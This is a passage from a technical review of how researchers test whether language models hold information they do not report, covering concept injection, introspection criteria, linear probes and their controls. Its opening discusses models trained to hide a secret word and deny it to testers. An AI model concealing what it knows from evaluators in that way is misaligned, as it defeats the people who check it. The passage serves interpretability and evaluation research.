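- The model fails under several wordings, at least one of which requires it to use the information without naming it.
- There are enough samples per wording to set a useful limit. If the answer never appears in $n$ independent samples, the model's chance of giving it under that wording is below about $3/n$, at 95% confidence, so 100 samples give a limit of 3%.
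- The model gives the right answer no higher a probability of being true than wrong answers that fit the text equally well.
- At least one method that can overcome a trained denial also fails, in a conversation where the model has reason to use the information.
- The same procedure works on a model that is known to be hiding something similar.

It is tempting to skip the last condition, but without it the others are hard to interpret. Suppose a tester thinks there is an even chance that a model could state a certain word. The method finds such words in a fraction $s$ of the models that have them, and never finds one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model could still state the word is

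$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

With the May Taboo models, prefilling an answer with nothing before it had $s = 0.15$, so a failure would lower the tester's estimate only from 50% to 46%. Prefilling after three turns of the game had $s = 0.70$, and a failure would lower the estimate from 50% to 23%. Both updated estimates assume that the new model hides its word about as well as the Taboo models did. A failure would be even less informative if the new model had been trained more thoroughly in secrecy.

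"Unreported" is a weaker verdict than "latent", because a model that never had the information would fail every one of these tests too.

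## Checking that a self-report comes from the model's internal state

A correct self-report can mislead a tester as easily as a failed one, because it may not come from the model's internal state. Suppose someone asks the model that edited the nurse's letter whether it had worked out her job while editing, and it says yes. The answer may be true, but the model could have reread the letter, seen that the job is obvious and assumed it must have noticed. It could also be repeating what its training text says about language models, or guessing, with an even chance of being right. A report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes.

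### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models against four criteria:

- **Accuracy.** The model's description of its state is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to is accurate but ungrounded.
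- **Internality.** The dependence doesn't run through the model's own written output. A model that keeps mentioning the sea, notices this in its text and concludes that it is preoccupied with the sea has learned only what any reader could.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and only then give in to the push and add "love". Nothing in the model recognised the state before the word came out.

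Researchers test for grounding by altering an activation, keeping the text fixed and seeing whether the report changes. They use the same kind of intervention to test whether a model uses what it encodes. Lindsey says he has no direct test of the fourth criterion, so he tests it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes", so some further step has to connect the two.

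### Concept injection

Lindsey's method, concept injection, puts a known state into the model and then asks about it.

1. **Derive a vector.** The model reads "Tell me about bread", and the researcher records the activation just before its reply. Subtracting the average activation for other words leaves a vector for "bread". Lindsey did this for 50 random words.
2. **Explain the experiment.** A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
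3. **Inject.** The researcher adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. A layer about two thirds of the way up worked best.
4. **Ask.** The question is whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. **Score.** A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, counts a success only if the reply is coherent, claims detection, names the concept, and claims detection before it first mentions the concept. The last condition excludes models that infer the injection from their own text.

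Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and then reversed itself. That reply fails the internality criterion because the model had already written the word.

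Lindsey ran controls to test simpler explanations. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer is no, to check whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything. The rate of yes answers didn't rise. Another control tested whether the model claims detection only to get a chance to talk about the injected concept. The prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

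### How often models succeed

Two studies repeated the experiment on open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Lederman and Mahowald used larger models and 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026).

| Model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
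| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with its refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, by layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, by layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different injection strengths and scoring. The Gemma figures come from a fairly weak injection, and a stronger one raised detection to about 39%. The true false-alarm rates could also be higher than the reported zeros. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be up to about 10% when there are no false alarms in 30 trials, and up to about 3% when there are none in 100.

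The refusal direction is a pattern in the activations that makes a model decline requests. Removing it raised detection of injections sixfold, so training models to deny having inner states probably hides some of this ability. But post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, also seems to create the ability. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish each training stage, first claimed detection more often on injected trials than on control trials after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

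### Detecting that something happened, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald studied cases where models detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen made 4,733 such errors and said "apple" in 74.8% of them. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things, whereas models with partial access to the injected concept should have guessed something similar to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess the content.

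Their controls also show that some of the detection may be a readiness to say yes to strange questions. At one layer and strength, an injection led Qwen to report feeling that it had hands 29% of the time, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. It was clearly more likely to say this about itself only at some layers, and the results at those layers support introspection.

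Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected vectors to two groups of internal features. One group, the gates, pushes the model towards answering "No" by default. An injected vector activates the other group, many weaker features that suppress the gates. When the researchers set the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept, measured by prefilling a positive answer, fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming relies largely on other, later parts of the network.

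Asking where an injection happened avoids the bias towards yes. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked positions and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The researchers found a few attention heads (units that bring in information from other tokens) that carry the location, and others that determine whether the model reports a location. When they reset the second group, the model still encoded the location in the first group but tended to answer "none".

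A model that correctly reports where a vector was injected may be reading one conspicuous signal, because transformers pass information along in a way that leaves a trace of the injection even without training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and compared OLMo 3 32B's answers about the location with those of a probe trained on its activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model answered at chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even in a network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its training labels. Rubin and colleagues warn against inferring that a model that can locate an injection could also explain its reasoning.

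The gap between probe and model also depends on details such as the injection layer. At the same relative strength, the finished base model located 89.6% of injections at the lowest layer but only 37.7% at layer 6. Failure in a single setting is therefore weak evidence about what the model can report.

### Injections that the answer leaves out

In the experiments so far, the injection usually continued while the model replied. Lindsey also tested whether models' answers depend on their earlier internal states. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model said it had meant the word. The text was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

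In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector only while the model processed a first exchange with fixed wording, then removed it and asked whether a concept had been injected. The model could still use the stored results of that earlier processing, but its own text contained no clue about the injection. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document that explained how earlier activations reach later computation and quoted Lindsey's abstract, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

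The logit lens showed that after an injection, "yes" had a probability near 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The middle and late layers also carried information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up to 1.66 bits out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. At layer 62, under the best prompt, the lens identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread".

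A tester who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't report these injections. With the document, it could report many of them, so those were unexpressed but verbalizable. But the document doesn't help every model, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen also did about as well when wrongly told that researchers had changed its weights, which suggests that it couldn't tell what kind of change they had made. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points.

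### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

Another test needs no access to activations. If a model can consult its own internal state, it should know things about itself that an outsider with the same evidence doesn't. Philosophers call this privileged access, and a standard example is a person knowing that they are hungry.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned a model M1 to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would be an even number or what the reply's second character would be. They fine-tuned a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1. Then they compared the two on new kinds of prompt:

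$$\text{advantage} = \text{accuracy}(M_1 \text{ on } M_1) - \text{accuracy}(M_2 \text{ on } M_1)$$

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further fine-tuning, its predictions followed the new behaviour. The most likely mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the reply it would give and identifies the relevant property of that reply. Models predicted themselves poorly before they were fine-tuned to do it, and even afterwards they failed on long outputs such as stories.

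Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that M1 resembles itself more than M2 does, so it could win without consulting anything. Its judgments would match its behaviour for the same reason that two siblings' habits match. Their test therefore controls for similarity. For a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, a model's direct preference is

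$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

and $\Delta\text{Meta}$ is its preference when someone asks which sentence is better. The researchers measured how well the $\Delta\text{Meta}$ of model A correlates with the $\Delta\text{Direct}$ of model B, for every pairing of 21 open models. Introspection would appear as an extra boost when A and B are the same model, beyond what their similarity predicts. They found no such boost. A copy of the model trained from different random starting weights was about as predictable from A's answers as A itself.

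Both results can be right, because Song and colleagues tested models without special training, on grammar and word prediction, while Binder and colleagues had to train the ability into their models. But the similarity objection still applies to Binder and colleagues' result, because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways.

A second study by Song and other colleagues looked at whether a model can report its own sampling temperature. A model can sometimes say whether its temperature is high or low, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that another model given the same prompt and output did just as well. The answer could therefore have come from the text rather than from knowledge of an internal setting.

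Later comparisons have produced mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. The other models came from different families, so the comparison did not control for similarity between models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage for self-explanation after fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on claims about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for either. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable, which fits these results.

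### The dispute over what counts

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the report must come from a representation *about* another internal state. Every computation in a model uses internal states, including ones nobody calls introspection, such as classifying the mood of a film review. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows too large could detect injections reliably without any second-order computation.

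The researchers first examined experiments in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then predicts the labels of new sentences. A classifier that saw only the word vectors, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. The model could therefore have succeeded in the original experiments without access to its internal states.

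Concept injection passes that test, because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims with a "gaslight" condition, which leaves the activations unchanged but uses a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection on these trials too. They still couldn't tell injection trials from gaslight trials when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text.

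Zou and colleagues, who report positive results, reasonably reply that detecting an internal anomaly counts as introspection under Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. Lindsey's fourth criterion explicitly allows a model to recognise only that a thought was unusual. A gaslighting prompt also changes the model's activations, so a model that reports something odd may be right about its state but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept part of this. They say that a genuine monitor could detect a state without identifying its source, that passing their three-way test wouldn't prove second-order computation, and that their results don't show that models lack introspection. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

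Much of the dispute is therefore about how much "introspection" should imply. Both sides accept that some reports depend causally on changes inside the model. Under either definition, the gaslight result means that a model's statement that someone has injected a thought is weak evidence of tampering if its prompt was also strange.

### Evidence from the mechanism

Singh and colleagues call for evidence about how a model produces its reports. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer some, using ordinary decisions instead of injected vectors. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character has a hidden weight $p_i$ for each of five attributes, such as noise and price, and prefers the option with the higher

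$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \tilde{x}_i,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model saw only choices, never the weights. The weights were random, so common sense couldn't supply them, and the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't infer them from its earlier choices.

Early in training, the model used knowledge that it couldn't yet report accurately when asked in this way. At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by its choices correlated 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report its weights.

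To see what had changed, the researchers built 32 pairs of models, one on each checkpoint, and scored how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, while in the inaccurate ones reporting relied most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49. The researchers suggest that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them in layers early enough for its existing verbal-report mechanisms to access. In a smaller model that otherwise reported badly, restricting training to the first 10 to 20 of 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

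This is the best evidence so far that a natural report can share a cause with the behaviour it describes. It doesn't show that the model has the kind of separate monitoring process Singh and colleagues have in mind, since a model that re-ran its decision and read off the weights would show the same overlap. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't yet certify an individual model. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters came from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from the other, so some of the difference may reflect other effects of longer training. Atkinson and colleagues add that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a process unconnected to its decisions.

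### What a self-report shows about the level

Information can be verbalizable without introspection, because the model may work out the nurse's job only when someone asks. The checks matter when researchers claim that the model already had the information while editing the letter. To support that claim, they could leave the letter unchanged, alter the pattern for her job in the activations from the editing stage, and see whether the model's account of what it had inferred also changes.

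An accurate report that fails the grounding test is not evidence about the state it describes. The model may still encode and use the content but be unable to report it, in which case the report is a confabulation that happens to be correct. A report that another model could have produced from the same text has a similar weakness, though it still shows that the model can put the content into words.

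A self-report can also show that a model can verbalize one piece of information while leaving open whether it can verbalize another. When Qwen detects an injection but wrongly names the concept as "apple", the fact that something unusual happened is verbalizable. The injected concept may be latent, or Qwen may be able to report it under a different prompt.

How much to trust a single report depends on how common the reported state is. Take a model with Opus 4.1's 20% success rate and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the highest rate consistent with its 100 clean controls. If half of all trials contain an injection, a reported injection is about 87% likely to be real. If only one trial in a hundred contains one, the probability is about 6%. A failure to report is much weaker evidence. Starting from even odds, it lowers the probability of an injection only to about 45%. A tester who wants to know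 whether an unreported state was present has to look for it in the activations.

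## Testing whether activations hold more than the model's answers

Linear probes are the main tool for finding information that is missing from a model's answers. They are very simple classifiers, so when one succeeds, the model has usually done most of the processing needed to extract the information. But a probe can also succeed for reasons largely unrelated to the model's knowledge, and most disputes about hidden knowledge are about whether researchers have ruled those reasons out.

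### Training and scoring a probe

To build the probe in the nurse example, researchers would run the model on each labelled letter and save the activation at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the letter. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{nurse}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. The weights define a direction, and the probe's score depends only on how far an activation lies along it.

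A probe's accuracy on its training letters means little, because Llama 3 8B's activations contain 4,096 numbers each and a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 letters, even a random one. Researchers therefore test the probe on new letters. They also need a separate set for choosing the layer, because a layer may score best on the test letters by luck. They then report accuracy, or AUC if they want a measure that doesn't depend on the probe's threshold for answering yes.

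Fifty labelled questions can be enough to find a useful direction in a model's activations. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took the activation for each question with its right answer, subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers, and averaged the differences. New answers that lay further along this direction were more likely to be right. When the researchers subtracted the activation for a blank answer instead, they got a direction that tracked whether an answer was present. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the first direction picked the right option 66.5% of the time for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4% for the model's own answer probabilities and 27.6% for the second direction.

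### Hidden knowledge as a difference in ranking

To show that activations hold more than answers do, researchers have to measure both in the same way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any method that gives each answer a score. Then

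$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. $K$ is therefore the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly. Random scores give about 0.5.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can also use activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score $T$ has a higher average $K$ than every external score:

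$$\overline{K}(T) > \max_{S\ \text{external}} \overline{K}(S) + \Delta$$

The margin $\Delta$ excludes differences that could be due to chance.

Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores. The first is the probability that the model generates an answer, and the second corrects that probability for length. The third is the "True" probability introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, which measures whether the model endorses an answer when asked about it. Because these scores cover both what the model says and what it would say if asked, a probe that beats all three is evidence of latent knowledge.

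One of their real examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for two right answers and three of the four wrong ones.

| Answer | Answer probability | "True" probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
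| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| $K$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |

The two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and three wrong ones, "BMW", "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", make six pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above "BMW Group" and "BMW engines" but below "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so $K = 2/6$. By the "True" probability, "Volvo Buses" ranks above "BMW" and "BMW engines" but ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count, and "Volvo" ranks above only "BMW engines", so $K = 3/6$. The probe ranks both right answers above all three wrong ones, so $K = 6/6$. With the fourth wrong answer, "Stellantis", the three values are 0.375, 0.625 and 1.

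The probe scored every answer below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected even the correct ones. This doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, a general bias towards "True" can't lower a model's $K$, so the bias that made the small model in the logic task answer YES every time can't explain a gap measured this way.

$K$ compares only answers to the same question, while AUC usually compares answers across all questions. A probe can therefore score well on AUC by recognising easy questions and rating every answer to them highly, but this strategy does no better than chance on $K$.

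### What the Inside-Out experiment found

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, three open models from 2024. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they collected the model's top answer and 1,000 randomly sampled answers, and added the right answer if it was missing. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were right.

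They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, they gave the probe the model's right answer and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature, so it learned to compare answers to the same question. If they had included questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned only to detect whether the model knew the topic.

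The probe's average $K$ was significantly higher than that of the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The "True" probability was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small because this score was much better than the other external scores for that model. A tester who compared the probe only with how likely Llama was to say each answer would have greatly overestimated Llama's hidden knowledge.

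In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that no other correct wording had appeared. If an answer never appears in 1,000 attempts, the chance of the model giving it to that prompt is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The probe is also unlikely to have just ranked answers by their probability under the model. The right answers in its training data were the model's first choices, so a probe that had learned to prefer probable answers would have ranked the answers the model never produced low.

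The information had some practical value. The models' top answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to samples that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

These results are good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the three external scores, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't report it. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the "True" score came from prompting the model without further training. It would be fairer to also compare the probe with a model fine-tuned to judge answers to those 2,000 questions. The researchers used one wording per question, and they acknowledge that a carefully designed instruction might have worked much better. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external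 score, and no experiment can try them all.

### Whether the output already contains the information

Villuri and colleagues argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. In their logic task, a probe's advantage over the model's scores for YES and NO shrank from 0.076 AUC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion.

Comparing output scores with a probe helps diagnose a model whose answers are no better than chance. If the output scores rank the cases well, the model has the information but uses the wrong threshold. Adjusting the threshold with one number fitted on other problems raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. If the probe does well but the output scores don't, the information is hidden in the stronger sense. If both fail, the model may lack the information. Some information did remain hidden in the 4-billion-parameter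 model, where the probe correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 conclusions the model got wrong.

This result doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, which relies on how answers are ranked, because moving the cutoff doesn't change a ranking. The tasks also differ, since the logic problems contain all the information the model needs, while the questions about books and spouses test its memory. But the result shows that a probe's advantage over the model's answers depends heavily on which score researchers compare it with.

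Armstrong and colleagues report that, across five models, their method beat the models' answer probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions. But the "True" probability outperformed answer probability in every *Inside-Out* test, so comparing their method with a stronger output score might shrink that advantage.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested how much activations add to a detector of wrong answers that already has the information in the output. Adding them raised the AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a second task, which depended on whether certain identifiers exist, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, because knowing which identifier the question was about was enough for an AUC of 0.98 with Qwen. All four gains were statistically significant,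 so the activations did contain a small amount of extra information.

The gap also depends on what the test measures. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a small gap on tests of knowledge and larger ones on tests of reasoning and social bias. On one bias test, the right answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The paper suggests that the model's tendency to give definite answers overrides what it encodes. But the probes would also have learned from their training labels that "undetermined" is often right, and the model was not given this information.

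*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports the most favourable result for hidden knowledge in larger models. It tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. Linear models trained on activations, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language models did in text, most clearly for less common statistics. But the comparison used only one external score, the text output, so the result doesn't meet the stricter definition of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*.

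### Facts that newer models recall only sometimes

Outside researchers can't probe the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the models' activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues instead compared what 13 models could produce under different conditions, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it, with the answer removed. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model may say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there.

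GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models encoded but failed to recall without it. The models were worse at answering reversed questions than ordinary ones, but for both kinds they were equally good at recognising the right answer among several options.

These facts are verbalizable by the definitions used here, because the model wrote them in at least one context that didn't contain the answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may also bring out the hidden knowledge found in earlier studies. One could test this directly by taking the *Inside-Out* questions that a model failed 1,000 times and giving it the passages where the answers appear, each cut off just before the answer.

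Two other papers suggest that some of these facts are easier to reach than they seem. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that letting a model reason produces answers that are otherwise practically unreachable, even to simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that training can improve their recall. A tester should therefore let the model reason about a fact before classifying it as latent.

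In nearly all of this work, a right answer may be a good guess, and a wrong one may concern a fact that the model never encountered. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of model knowledge, including those that use probes, for rarely checking what the model saw in training.

### When the probe has learned the task itself

A probe with enough labelled examples may learn to do a task that the model never did. A probe for nurses, for example, could memorise that certain hospitals or towns go with certain jobs. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they call a control task. The researcher gives each recurring item, such as each town, a random label, then trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels in new letters. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which town has which label. The useful figure is the difference:

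$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If the probe gets 90% on jobs and 85% on random town labels, we can learn little about the model from its success on jobs. Memorisation is a poor explanation for that success if the probe gets only 52% on the random labels.

A probe can also learn patterns specific to one kind of question, so a stricter check is to test it on a kind absent from its training. Villuri and colleagues trained their probe on problems with 29 logical structures and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for every structure. The AUC was at least 0.90 each time. *Inside-Out* used different facts for training and testing, but both sets covered the same four relations, so its probe may have learned something specific to record labels or spouses. Training it on three relations and testing it on the fourth would show how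 much this matters.

A probe's failure on a new kind of question is harder to interpret. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes for truthfulness generalised only among tasks that require similar skills. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular correctness directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions in two small models. A model might encode correctness differently for each kind of task, or each probe might rely on different superficial cues. *Revealing economic facts* offers some evidence against the superficial-cue explanation in its own domain, because its method could estimate a statistic from activations more accurately than the model's text output did, without labelled examples of that statistic.

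### When the probe detects a correlate

Even a probe that generalises may be detecting something that only correlates with the property. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from their logic problems, so that it was impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Many of the invalid conclusions were negated sentences, which tended to sound implausible on their own. The best evidence that the probe detects validity comes from invalid conclusions that use the same words as valid ones but swap who does what. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

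Probes did worse when the models wrote their own conclusions. A classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of at least 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Probes on the activations reached at most 0.837. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see without access to the activations.

This control is stricter when the comparison classifier is better at predicting from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict whether a model's answer would be right from the first 48 tokens of its output, before it had stated an answer. A probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word counts and 0.515 for superficial features of the text, so the probe seemed to have found information beyond the text. But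 a fine-tuned language model predicted better from the same text than the word-count classifier did, and the paper concludes that activations do not beat every text classifier. The activations still carried a signal when the comparison was between two answers to the same question.

Researchers can also hold a known correlate constant. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a small model's activations to predict where a much larger model would be confident about the next token. The two models tend to be confident in the same places, so a probe could succeed by detecting the small model's own confidence. To control for this, they trained separate probes on tokens where the small model was about equally confident. They also tried predicting from the small model's initial representation of each token, before any layer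 had processed it.

A model with random weights is another useful baseline, since it has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues showed in their injection experiments that a probe can do much better than chance even on such a network.

The best control for claims that a model knows whether it will be right is another model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different model that had read the same question. Across all questions, probes that used the model's own activations were not consistently more accurate. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be how hard a question is, which another model can also represent.

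This comparison can hide knowledge, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions where only one model was right. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on these factual questions and none in mathematics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper reasonably explains that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent.

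These findings are weaker evidence against *Inside-Out* than they may seem, because they concern whether a model will answer a question correctly. The question's difficulty is a strong clue to that, but it doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones to the same question, which is what $K$ measures. However, *Inside-Out* didn't use another model's activations as a control. If a probe on Llama's activations could rank Gemma's answers equally well, the ranking would be weak evidence about what Gemma in particular knows.

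### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable

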